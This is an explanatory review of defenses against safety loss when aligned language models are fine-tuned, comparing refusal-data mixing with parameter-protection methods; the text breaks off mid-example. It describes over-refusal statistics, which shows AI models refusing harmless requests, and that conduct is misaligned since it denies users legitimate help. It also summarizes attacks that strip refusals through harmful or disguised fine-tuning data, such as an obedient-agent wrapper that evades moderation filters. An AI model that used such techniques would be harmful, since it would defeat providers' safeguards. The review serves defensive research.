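# Parameter protection versus safety-data mixing: how defenses against safety loss in fine-tuning compare

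## Why fine-tuning weakens refusal, and two ways to prevent it

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developer first trains it on an enormous quantity of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but does not make it follow instructions or refuse dangerous ones. A later stage of training, called alignment, does that. Developers show the model sample instructions with good answers (instruction tuning) and adjust it according to people's preferences among its outputs (reinforcement learning from human feedback). An aligned model will explain how to bake bread but decline to explain how to build a bomb.

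Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. A law firm might want a model that writes in its house style, or a school might want one that solves arithmetic problems step by step. Users who hold a model's weights can do this training themselves. Others upload their examples to a company that trains the model and hosts the result. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) studies this second arrangement, which it calls fine-tuning as a service. The provider controls the training procedure but not what users upload, and it is still responsible for what the finished model writes.

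Fine-tuning tends to weaken refusal, sometimes even when every example in the user's data is harmless. Two defenses are applied during or just after training. Parameter protection limits changes to the weights thought to be responsible for safety. Safety-data mixing, which is much simpler, adds a few hundred refusal examples to the user's data. Researchers have proposed many versions of parameter protection, but it is far from clear that they work better than mixing.

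### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers arranged in large matrices. Each training step measures the probability the model assigns to the desired answer for an example, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, which takes a lot of memory and produces a complete new copy of the model for each task.

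*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, a now-standard method that trains fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. For a given weight matrix W₀, LoRA keeps W₀ fixed and adds two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer turns an input x into W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. Training changes only A and B. Because B starts as all zeros, the model at first behaves exactly as it did before, and the product BA becomes the weight update as training proceeds. After training, the user can add BA to W₀ and run the model at its original speed.

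LoRA saves weights because the inner dimension shared by A and B, called the rank, is often tiny compared with the width of the layer. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8 as typical. A full matrix of that width holds 4,096 × 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million. The two LoRA matrices together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096), or 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file that a user must store per task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

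A rank-8 update can change a layer's response along only eight independent directions, so it has fewer ways to damage safety. The whole change is also contained in BA, separate from the original weights, so a defender can inspect it or remove part of it.

### How much refusal fine-tuning removes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can weaken refusal. They fine-tuned two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers. This took five weight updates for Llama-2 and cost less than 20 cents for GPT-3.5. Both models then complied with many harmful requests that were not among the ten. To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 330 harmful requests covering 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit,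 and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. They mainly report the share of answers that scored 5.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusal, but less. After one pass through Alpaca, a widely used dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, both models gave more harmful answers, although none of Alpaca's examples are meant to cause this.

The effect persists in newer models. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples and tested it on Qi's set of harmful requests, with GPT-4o mini as judge.

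| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% | Qi and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | Guo and colleagues |
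| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% | Guo and colleagues |

The run that produced the 75.4% figure also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the training was harsh enough to damage more than refusal. LoRA on the same 100 examples barely changed the MMLU score and did not increase harmful answers, but LoRA on 5,000 examples did increase them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was less affected. LoRA on 5,000 examples raised its rate of harmful answers only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

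The size of the loss depends on the model, the data and the training recipe, and sometimes there is no loss. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics and found that it still refused 97.8% of harmful requests. After the same recipe with Alpaca, it refused 49.6%. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) ran LoRA on four small models with harmless data. Safety generally fell during the first two passes through the data and then recovered, and both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began. A defense tested only where plain fine-tuning does no harm will therefore look effective.

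### Two remedies

Parameter protection assumes that a model's safety depends on identifiable weights. A defender could then find those weights, or the directions in which they must not move, and freeze, project or regularize them while the rest of the model learns the task. Guo and colleagues offer some support for this assumption. They measured how strongly a model's refusals respond to small changes in each block of its weights, and compared this with its answers to science questions. The most sensitive direction in each block accounted for 49% of the total sensitivity for refusal and 27% for science, and the concentration was greatest in the last layers. This difference doesn't show that safety has weights of its own. If the same directions also serve the user's task, protecting them reduces accuracy. Refusal can also still weaken if it depends on weights outside the protected set.

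Mixing is based on the idea that a model keeps its ability to refuse by practicing it during fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues suggested that the loss of refusal may be a case of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old ability while learning a new one, and Alssum and colleagues build their whole study on that reading. Mixing therefore adds harmful requests with refusals to the fine-tuning data, sometimes alongside sensitive but harmless requests with proper answers. Guo and colleagues also have a suggestive result here. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples had broken refusal, training on just 10 safety examples brought harmful answers down to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. However, they added the safety examples after fine-tuning rather than mixing them in during it. Their tests of general ability (MMLU and two question-answering sets)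 would also not show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

### Four quantities to measure

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, so a lower ASR is safer. If a model answers 33 of Qi's 330 requests harmfully, its ASR is 10%.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests that look sensitive, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. XSTest, a common test for it, has 250 such requests. A model that refuses 25 of them has an over-refusal rate of 10%. Measuring over-refusal matters because a model that refuses everything has a perfect ASR of 0%.

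Task accuracy is how well the model does what the user fine-tuned it for. Alssum and colleagues test mathematics on 500 problems, so a model that solves 110 of them scores 22%.

The harmful fraction is the share of the user's training examples that pair a harmful request with a compliant answer. If 500 of 5,000 examples are harmful, the fraction is 0.1. Alssum and colleagues hold the total constant, so a higher fraction also means fewer mathematics problems to learn from. Some of the accuracy that a model loses at high fractions is therefore unrelated to any defense.

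Heimann and Jacob show in a small experiment why ASR or refusal alone can mislead. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics with LoRA, which raised its accuracy from 58.2% to 68.4%. Its refusal of harmful requests fell from 95.5% to 81.0%, but its refusal of harmless requests also fell, from 19.8% to 7.3%. The gap between the two rates, a rough gauge of how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, narrowed by only two points. The model had mostly become more willing to answer any request. A defense that only raised both rates again would restore the over-refusal along with the caution.

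### What a fair comparison needs

Defenses should be compared on the same starting model and the same user data, because refusal depends on the data used for fine-tuning. Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate was 97.8% after fine-tuning on mathematics and 49.6% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Published work often doesn't keep these conditions the same. Vishnubhotla and colleagues examined two highly cited protection methods, Safe LoRA and SaLoRA, and found that their developers had fine-tuned different layers with different ranks, learning rates and numbers of passes, and had evaluated the results with different harmful questions and judges.

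The judge that decides whether an answer is harmful can be a list of refusal phrases, a classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard, or a general model working from a rubric. These judges can disagree. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compares phrase matching with Llama Guard on 91,090 answers to harmful requests and finds that they conflict on 9,653. In 8,917 of those cases, the answer contains no stock refusal but Llama Guard rates it safe, for instance because the model replied with advice to be kind to people online. Across all the answers, phrase matching would report a failure rate about nine percentage points higher than Llama Guard, a larger difference than many of those between rival defenses. Results also depend on the test questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that after mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B was well below its starting level of harm on one benchmark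 and above it on another.

Each method also needs proper tuning, as the same group's results for Safe LoRA show. On Llama-3.1-8B and mathematics, ordinary LoRA reached 68.5% accuracy with 6.9% harmful answers. Safe LoRA reached 49.7% accuracy with 2.5% harmful answers under the settings that minimised harm, and 67.8% with 3.2% under those that maximised accuracy. An experimenter could therefore make Safe LoRA appear to reduce accuracy sharply or hardly at all by reporting only one of these results. Mixing also needs tuning, chiefly of the number and kind of safety examples. Testing it with one arbitrary number of examples against a protection method whose settings were searched extensively is unfair to mixing. Vishnubhotla and colleagues sensibly propose setting a performance target on the user's task, tuning every method towards it, and comparing safety at that point.

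The methods being compared should also use similar amounts of compute, because extra training can change both safety and accuracy whatever the method. Suppose a user has 5,000 examples, a batch size of 5 and three passes through the data, which makes 3,000 training steps. Adding 250 safety examples raises this to 3,150, an increase of only 5%, but a method that draws a batch of safety data at every step does considerably more work. Compute used to search over settings should be counted as well. Results also vary by chance. Across five repeats of plain fine-tuning, Heimann and Jacob report a spread of 1.7 points in harmful refusal, and 4.3 points for one of their alternatives, so a lead of two or three points in a single run is weak evidence that one method is better.

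A comparison of these defenses has to report harmful compliance, over-refusal and task accuracy together, and someone should read the models' answers. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions, some of the models began to answer harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard marked many of those letters as unsafe.

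## Adding refusal examples to the fine-tuning data

Safety-data mixing changes the training data but not the training procedure, so a provider that already offers fine-tuning can run it with existing code. The finished model answers as fast as before. Papers that include it as a baseline usually call it SafeInstr, but their versions differ in the source, number and format of the safety examples, and some leave a model more harmful than plain fine-tuning does.

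### The procedure and its loss

The provider first needs harmful requests paired with refusals. It can take requests from a public collection and have a language model write the refusals, use a ready-made safety dataset, or have the aligned model write both. It can also include sensitive but harmless requests with helpful answers, so the model does not learn to refuse everything that sounds dangerous.

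Next, the provider decides how many safety examples to use. Published experiments have used from about 1% to 50% safety data. Some researchers add the safety examples on top of the user's data, which lengthens training. Others keep the total constant by dropping some of the user's examples, which leaves the model fewer examples of the task to learn from.

The provider then shuffles the two sets together, which spreads the refusals across the whole run, and trains as usual. With 500 refusals, 5,000 task examples and batches of five, about 38% of batches contain at least one refusal, so the model rarely trains for long on the task alone.

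For each example, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the desired answer. Write L_task for the average loss over the task examples, L_safe for the average over the safety examples, and r for the share of safety examples in the mixture. The average loss over the whole mixture is

(1 − r) · L_task + r · L_safe

Dividing by 1 − r does not change which weights minimise this, and gives

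L_task + λ · L_safe, where λ = r / (1 − r)

With 500 safety examples and 5,000 task examples, r is 500/5,500, or about 0.091, and λ is 0.091/0.909, or 0.1. The weight λ is the number of safety examples divided by the number of task examples. Doubling the safety examples to 1,000 doubles it to 0.2, and a half-and-half mixture has a weight of 1. The formula assumes that every example counts equally. Many training programs instead average over tokens (the word pieces that a model predicts), so a one-sentence refusal counts for less than a page of worked mathematics.

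Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, write the objective in this form and derive a bound on the loss of safety that tightens as λ grows. The safety term does not depend on which weights carry safety, so any weight may move as long as the refusals stay likely.

### A recipe for models that had no alignment

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) drew 2,000 questions at random from a dataset of hired workers' attempts to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each question as an instruction. For example, "How do I break into a house?" became a request to write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house. GPT-3.5 Turbo also wrote a safe response to each instruction, usually a refusal, and the researchers reviewed the responses by hand. They then added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of these pairs to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and trained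 three models (LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B) with LoRA for four passes through the data.

A separate model scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. Harm scores fell with as few as 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce them substantially. General ability did not suffer. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, LLaMA 7B scored 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

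Adding safety examples increased over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues asked each model 50 harmless questions from an early version of XSTest, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" After training with 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave over-cautious answers to more than half of them. The researchers suspected that the training data had too few harmless requests of this sort. In their setup, 2,000 safety examples have a weight of 2,000/20,000 = 0.1, the same as 500 examples among 5,000. The "few hundred examples" usually described can therefore have a large weight when the user's dataset is small.

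All three models were pretrained but had not been aligned. After training on Alpaca alone, LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions checked. The safety examples had to teach refusal almost from scratch. Later papers instead start from an aligned model and add safety examples so that it keeps refusing while it learns the user's task.

The range of 500 to 1,000 examples therefore does not carry over directly. An aligned model may need fewer, as suggested by the recovery Guo and colleagues saw after only 10 safety examples. Heimann and Jacob found that plain fine-tuning can also lower an aligned model's over-refusal, so a higher rate after mixing may partly be a return to the model's original rate.

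### How many examples, and of what kind

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked more closely at the choice of examples. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and drew their safety examples from the Bianchi dataset. A classifier sorted that dataset into four kinds:

- refusals of harmful requests
- safe but compliant answers to harmful requests
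- refusals of harmless requests
- ordinary answers to harmless requests

The researchers added 50 examples of one kind at a time, in ten random draws. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. The researchers then compared selecting examples at random from the whole dataset with selecting only these refusals, spread evenly over categories of harm. The table gives the ASR on SALAD-Bench, a large set of harmful requests that includes versions strengthened with attack techniques.

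| Safety examples added to 20,000 | ASR, random selection | ASR, refusals spread over harm categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Most of the gain comes from the first 500 examples, and doubling that number takes off less than two more points. Careful selection takes off seven points at 150 examples but less than one at 500, which is within the variation between runs. A provider with a few hundred good refusals can therefore choose among them at random, at least when the pool is as clean as this one.

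### When safety data make a model less safe

Other pools of safety data work much worse. Fang and colleagues compared several sources of safety data in otherwise identical experiments. They fine-tuned four aligned models on five harmless tasks (two sets of mathematics problems, sentence completion, pronoun resolution and medical questions), with safety data making up 10% of the mixture, and ran each experiment three times. Their harmful score, another name for ASR, is the share of answers to harmful requests that the classifier WildGuard flags as unsafe, averaged over four test sets.

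Aegis and BeaverTails are publicly available safety datasets. For the last column of the table, the model wrote its own safety examples before fine-tuning.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No mixing | Aegis | BeaverTails | Written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.60% | 0.95% | 2.53% | 14.01% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.73% | 6.28% | 3.62% | 31.60% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.39% | 16.41% | 11.78% | 42.21% | 10.70% |
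| Mistral 7B | 37.25% | 45.54% | 12.81% | 43.42% | 13.68% |

With the same proportion of safety data, Llama 3 ended up either ten times safer or five times more harmful than under plain fine-tuning. Task accuracy barely changed in most cases. The main exception was Mistral on pronoun resolution, where accuracy fell from 82% to 73% with its own examples, though results varied widely across the three runs.

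Fang and colleagues kept only the BeaverTails answers labeled "safe", so they did not knowingly train the models on harmful answers. They blame noise in data that nobody had verified for this use. Part of the problem is that the label marks answers judged harmless, which are not necessarily refusals.

*DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the safety data it used. The request is "How can I slip an insect into someone's food?", and the reference answer tells a story about a friend who loves eating bugs and starts to explain how to serve one. Llama 3 and similar aligned models would normally refuse this request, and the model in the example did. Training on the reference answer makes that answer more likely, so it replaces a refusal with helpful advice. Enough examples like this amount to a mild version of the harmful fine-tuning that Qi and colleagues carried out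 on purpose.

Zhang and colleagues tested random mixing on seven harmless tasks, including code generation and translation. They used one safety example per 100 task examples, which comes to between about 70 and 100 in total. They also devised a way to pick better examples. For each candidate, they take the model's internal activations for the dataset's answer and for the answer the model gives on its own. They measure how much closer each lies to typical refusals than to typical compliance:

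s(answer) = cos(h, C_refuse) − cos(h, C_comply)

Here h is the activation for the request and answer together, C_refuse and C_comply are the average activations over 100 refusals and 100 compliant answers, and cos is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way. The method averages s over all layers and ranks the candidates by s(dataset's answer) − s(model's own answer). A high value means that the dataset's answer refuses the request and the model's own answer does not. The insect example has a negative value, so it falls to the bottom of the ranking.

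| Model | Plain fine-tuning | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, selected | Aegis, random | Aegis, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2% | 59.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1% | 50.1% | 12.3% | 13.8% | 4.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 88.3% | 62.4% | 37.8% | 30.0% |

These averages also combine inconsistent results from different fine-tuning tasks. Random mixing with BeaverTails raised Llama 3's ASR from 16% to 79% after training on pronoun resolution but left it at 14% after training on translation. Random mixing with Aegis made Qwen2.5 safer on average but raised its ASR from 18% to 27% after training on medical questions. The exact figures also need some caution, because Zhang and colleagues report 13.7% for Llama 3 with selected BeaverTails examples in one comparison and 17.2% in another that appears to use the same setup.

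Missing refusals are only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues also tried the Pham method, which keeps only refusals and spreads them over harm categories. On BeaverTails, it lowered Llama 3's ASR from 59% to 28%, still higher than the 20% from plain fine-tuning. Either the classifier let some compliant answers through or the dataset's refusals are poor, and the experiment doesn't show which.

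### Hard examples work better and cost more

Of the data sources that Fang and colleagues tried on Llama 3, the examples that the model wrote for itself gave the lowest harmful score. The method for producing them, called GR-SAP, works as follows:

1. The researchers prompt the model as though it had just refused a request in some area, such as theft or self-harm, and let it fill in the request. They do this for 38 areas.
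2. They remove near-duplicates, off-topic requests and text that looks trivial or garbled.
3. The model answers each remaining request.
4. Where WildGuard flags an answer as unsafe, they tell the model that the request is harmful, ask it to refuse, and keep the refusal in place of the original answer.
5. They fill half of the safety data with these corrected examples, if there are enough of them, and half with requests that the model had already handled safely.

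The whole process takes about 13 minutes on one high-end GPU, and the provider can reuse the result for every customer.

On Llama 3, the correction in step 4 produced nearly all of the benefit. Mixing in the raw examples gave a harmful score of 5.91%, hardly better than the 6.28% with no mixing. Removing the unsafe answers gave 4.99%, and correcting them gave 0.58%. That is well below the model's 3.73% before fine-tuning, so GR-SAP added refusals that Llama 3 had lacked, as well as preserving its existing alignment. On OLMo 2, which started at 0.60%, these choices made little difference.

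In a cleaner experiment, Zhang and colleagues confirmed that difficulty matters. They split harmful requests from Aegis into those a model already refused and those it answered, then gave every request the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models, training on the requests the model had answered led to a lower ASR than training on those it had refused.

Fang and colleagues measured harmful answers and task accuracy but not over-refusal, which weakens the evidence for GR-SAP. One of their examples is a request for a vivid murder scene for a crime novel. They treat Llama 3's agreement to write it as a safety failure, so the correction step would teach the model to refuse, which many novelists would call over-refusal.

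Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, show how large this drawback can be. They collected jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's refusals with role-play or hypothetical framing, and kept those that sometimes worked on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained the model on the 1,194 most successful, each paired with one of its own safe answers. They compared this with training on a random half of the same prompts, and with versions that alternated each jailbreak prompt with a harmless prompt in the same style, answered helpfully.

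| Training data | ASR on jailbreaks | Refusal of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusal of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half plus harmless look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half plus harmless look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

A control run of the same length on ordinary harmless prompts raised the refusal rate on look-alikes to only 32%, so most of the jump to 84% came from the safety data. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data removed much of the over-refusal but raised ASR by a few points, and every version still refused more than the original model. With look-alikes included, training on the hardest examples gave a lower ASR than training on random ones, but the model refused far more prompts that only looked like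 jailbreaks. Gupta and colleagues trained on no user task, so their proportion of safety data was far higher than in a 5% or 10% mixture, and the effect in ordinary mixing should be smaller. Still, Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of safety data mixed with grade-school mathematics and found that lower ASR generally came with more refusals on XSTest.

Mixing in more ordinary instructions may also reduce over-refusal, although the evidence is thin. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model whose refusal examples were expanded to 1,539 while the number of general instructions stayed the same. The general share of the mixture fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. When only the general share was varied, from 10% to 60%, over-refusal ranged from 5.4% to 21.2% without a steady trend. Each share had a single training run and the test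 had 184 prompts, so some of that variation is probably chance.

Adding more safety data can make the model less safe. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of GR-SAP data from 10% to 30% alongside grade-school mathematics, Llama 3's harmful score on one set of jailbreaks rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. They suggest that the extra data blur the boundary the model has learned. There may also have been too few corrected examples, since fewer than a tenth of the model's own answers were unsafe to begin with.

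GR-SAP data are not always the best choice either. When Zhang and colleagues added one randomly chosen GR-SAP example per 100 task examples, Llama 3 reached an ASR of 12.0%, worse than with Aegis. They used a tenth as much safety data and a learning rate 100 times higher, and random selection does not preserve the deliberate balance between corrected and easy examples.

### Copying the format of the user's data

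A clean set of refusals can still fail if the user's data have an unusual format. Bianchi and colleagues saw a small sign of this when models trained on safety examples phrased as questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on examples phrased as instructions.

*Do as I Do (Safely)* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) studies users who upload harmless content, such as multiple-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, but format it so that training weakens the model's refusals. One method wraps every question in a text that casts the model as an absolutely obedient agent. Another uses a language model to rewrite each question and answer as an instruction and a full-sentence reply. A third combines the two. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged at most 0.61% of the examples, so a provider that screens uploads for harmful content would let almost all of them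 through.

The proposed defense rewrites the safety data to match the style of each user's data. The provider gives a language model four samples of the uploaded data and a safety example, and asks it to rewrite the example's request and refusal in the style of the samples. If the user's examples begin with the obedient-agent text, the rewritten safety examples will too. The fine-tuned model is then trained on refusals in the same format that the user will later apply to harmful requests, whereas ordinary refusal examples leave that format associated only with compliance.

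The table gives the ASR for Llama-2-7b-Chat on PIQA, the set of everyday physical questions, with safety data at 50%.

| Format of the user's data | No mixing | Ordinary mixing | Format-matched mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Obedient agent | 8.3% | 25.2% | 0.2% |
| Rewritten as instructions | 64.4% | 42.9% | 0.2% |
| Both | 79.8% | 77.1% | 0.2% |

Ordinary mixing did very little against the combined format, and it left the model less safe than no mixing when the user applied the obedient-agent text alone. It failed less badly on two other datasets. With GPT-3.5 and 10% safety data, ordinary mixing cut the attack success rate (ASR) for the obedient-agent format from 56% to 24%, while format-matched mixing cut it to zero. Format-matched mixing also needed little data on PIQA, where 1% usually brought the ASR below 5%.

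These results make a strong case for format matching when the user may be hostile, but a weaker one when the user is honest. Eiras and colleagues found that Llama-2-7b-Chat had an ASR of 0% on all seven of their tasks in the standard format, even without safety data. They concluded that honest users of this kind are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. Zhang and colleagues dispute this. They found substantial safety losses on similar tasks with Mistral, which was weakly aligned to begin with, and with all three of their models at a learning rate ten times higher. Users have a reason to choose that rate, since it generally improved task accuracy.

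Both findings can be right for their own settings. Llama-2-7b-Chat is an unusually cautious model, and Eiras and colleagues trained it gently, for one pass. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on harmless tasks with Aegis data, format matching lowered the ASR compared with random mixing by about 1.4 points on Llama 3, 4 points on Qwen2.5 and 8 points on Mistral. These reductions are useful but much smaller than the 77-point gap in the hostile case.

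Format matching also has drawbacks. Eiras and colleagues found that models trained with it usually refused more of 50 XSTest questions than models trained with ordinary mixing, though fewer than the original model, which refused 78%. The provider also has to rewrite the safety examples for each customer, and a hostile customer could design samples that trick the rewriting model into producing harmful answers.

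### What a strong mixing baseline includes

A fair test of mixing starts with checking that the answers to harmful requests are refusals, since a "safe" label does not guarantee it. The Bianchi examples are a reasonable default. Examples that the starting model fails on are better, provided the experimenter also counts false refusals.

A comparison should test several amounts of refusal data, just as it would test several settings of a rival method. The useful range depends on the data and the starting model, but a few values between 1% and 10% of the mixture would cover most of it in these experiments. A single run with 50 or 100 examples probably understates how well mixing can work, and a single run at 30% may overstate its side effects. The mixture should also include sensitive but harmless requests with helpful answers, and the results should include over-refusal rates.

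Ordinary chat-style refusals are adequate when users are honest and their task has a conventional format. If the experiment includes users who disguise their data, the refusal examples need to be disguised in the same way.

Few papers describe their mixing arm in enough detail to check all of this. But if mixing leaves a model less safe than plain fine-tuning does, the most likely causes are safety examples whose answers comply with harmful requests or a format that does not match the user's. Beating such a baseline is weak evidence for a parameter-protection method.

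## Freezing, projecting and regularizing safety-related weights

Parameter protection takes three main forms. A defender can freeze chosen weights, project an update to remove part of it, or regularize, which means adding a penalty to the training loss that grows as the weights move in unwanted ways. All three require the defender to first identify which weights or directions matter for safety. Some methods do this with safety data, and others use an unaligned checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from before alignment.

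| Method | Kind | Safety data needed | Unaligned checkpoint needed | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPFT | Freezing | Harmful and harmless requests, to locate the layers | No | During training |
| Safe LoRA | Projection | None | Yes | After training |
| SaLoRA | Projection | About 300 harmful requests with safe answers | No | During training |
| EWC | Regularization | Harmful requests with refusals | No | During training |
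| AsFT | Regularization | None | Yes | During training |

A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can use any of these methods. Someone who receives a model after another party has fine-tuned it can use only Safe LoRA. In their standard forms, at least, Safe LoRA and AsFT require both the unaligned and the aligned versions of a model. Meta and Alibaba publish both for many of their models, but outsiders can't use either method if a developer releases only the aligned version.

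### Freezing a band of layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7b-Chat. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared the internal vectors that harmful and harmless requests produce at each layer. They found that a small set of consecutive layers in the middle of the model, which they called the safety layers, is crucial for distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

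The start and end of the band of safety layers were found by multiplying the weights of candidate layers by a constant and observing how over-refusal changed. Harmless requests that sound dangerous are close to the line between answering and refusing, so a small change in the strength of the safety layers is likely to affect them first.

Their defense, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), trains as usual but sets the gradients of the safety layers to zero, so those weights never change. This saves some computation because the training program does not have to compute or store updates for the frozen layers, though it still has to pass the error signal back through them to reach earlier ones. Li, Yao and colleagues report that SPPFT preserves much of the model's refusal while maintaining task performance, and uses less computation than full fine-tuning. They did not compare it with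 safety-data mixing. In seminar slides on the paper, Baek lists the comparisons as full fine-tuning and freezing individual neurons.

Freezing a layer fixes its weights but not its inputs. The layers before the frozen band still train, so the safety layers may receive vectors unlike those they learned to recognise. The layers after the band also train, and they can learn to produce a helpful answer even when the safety layers correctly signal that the request is harmful. Guo and colleagues found that refusal's sensitivity to weight changes was most concentrated in the last layers, which SPPFT leaves free to train. They used a different measure from SPPFT's, so both findings can be true, but together they suggest that a model's safety depends on more than a single band of layers.

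Freezing weights also gives the model less room to learn the user's task, which *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes as an inherent limit of this family of methods. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, tested how well freezing preserves safety. They started from a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, froze the weights most relevant to safety, wherever they were in the model, and fine-tuned the rest. They measured harm with a score that averages results on direct harmful requests and three jailbreak methods.

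| Weights frozen | Harm score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 53.84 |
| 10% | 33.95 |
| 30% | 21.44 |
| 50% | 18.43 |
| 10%, after changing coordinates | 14.67 |

Freezing the first 10% of weights takes off about 20 points, but going from 30% to 50% takes off only three. Kim and colleagues argue that safety does not correspond to individual weights. Suppose refusal depends on the sum of two weights, which both start at 1. Freezing the first weight does not help much, because fine-tuning can push the second to 0 and halve the sum. The defender can solve this by rewriting the pair as a sum and a difference, then freezing the sum and letting fine-tuning change the difference.

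Their method, WSR-Tune, does this for whole weight matrices. It runs harmful requests with refusals through the model, finds the main directions of the activations entering each layer, and rewrites the layer's weights in those coordinates. The rewriting is a rotation, so it doesn't change the model's behavior before training starts. WSR-Tune then freezes the 10% of coefficients to which the safety loss is most sensitive. In the last row of the table, freezing 10% of the weights in these coordinates preserved more safety than freezing half of them in the ordinary coordinates.

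### Projecting after training

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, edit the finished LoRA update, so their method needs no safety data and no extra training. For each layer, they subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned ones:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

They call V the alignment matrix, because it records everything that alignment training changed in that layer. They then build a matrix P from it and multiply the fine-tuning update D by P:

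P = VVᵀ / ‖V‖_F

Here Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖V‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of V's entries. Multiplying an update by P steers it towards the directions in which alignment moved the weights. Doing this to every layer would remove much of what the model learned in fine-tuning, so Safe LoRA replaces D with PD only in layers where the cosine similarity between the two is below a threshold τ. A similarity below τ means the layer has drifted too far from the alignment directions.

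For example, let a layer have two weights, with V = (3, 4)ᵀ and τ = 0.5. The norm of V is 5, so P has rows (1.8, 2.4) and (2.4, 3.2).

- For D = (1, 0)ᵀ, PD is (1.8, 2.4)ᵀ. The cosine between D and PD is 1.8/3 = 0.6, which is above the threshold, so Safe LoRA keeps D.
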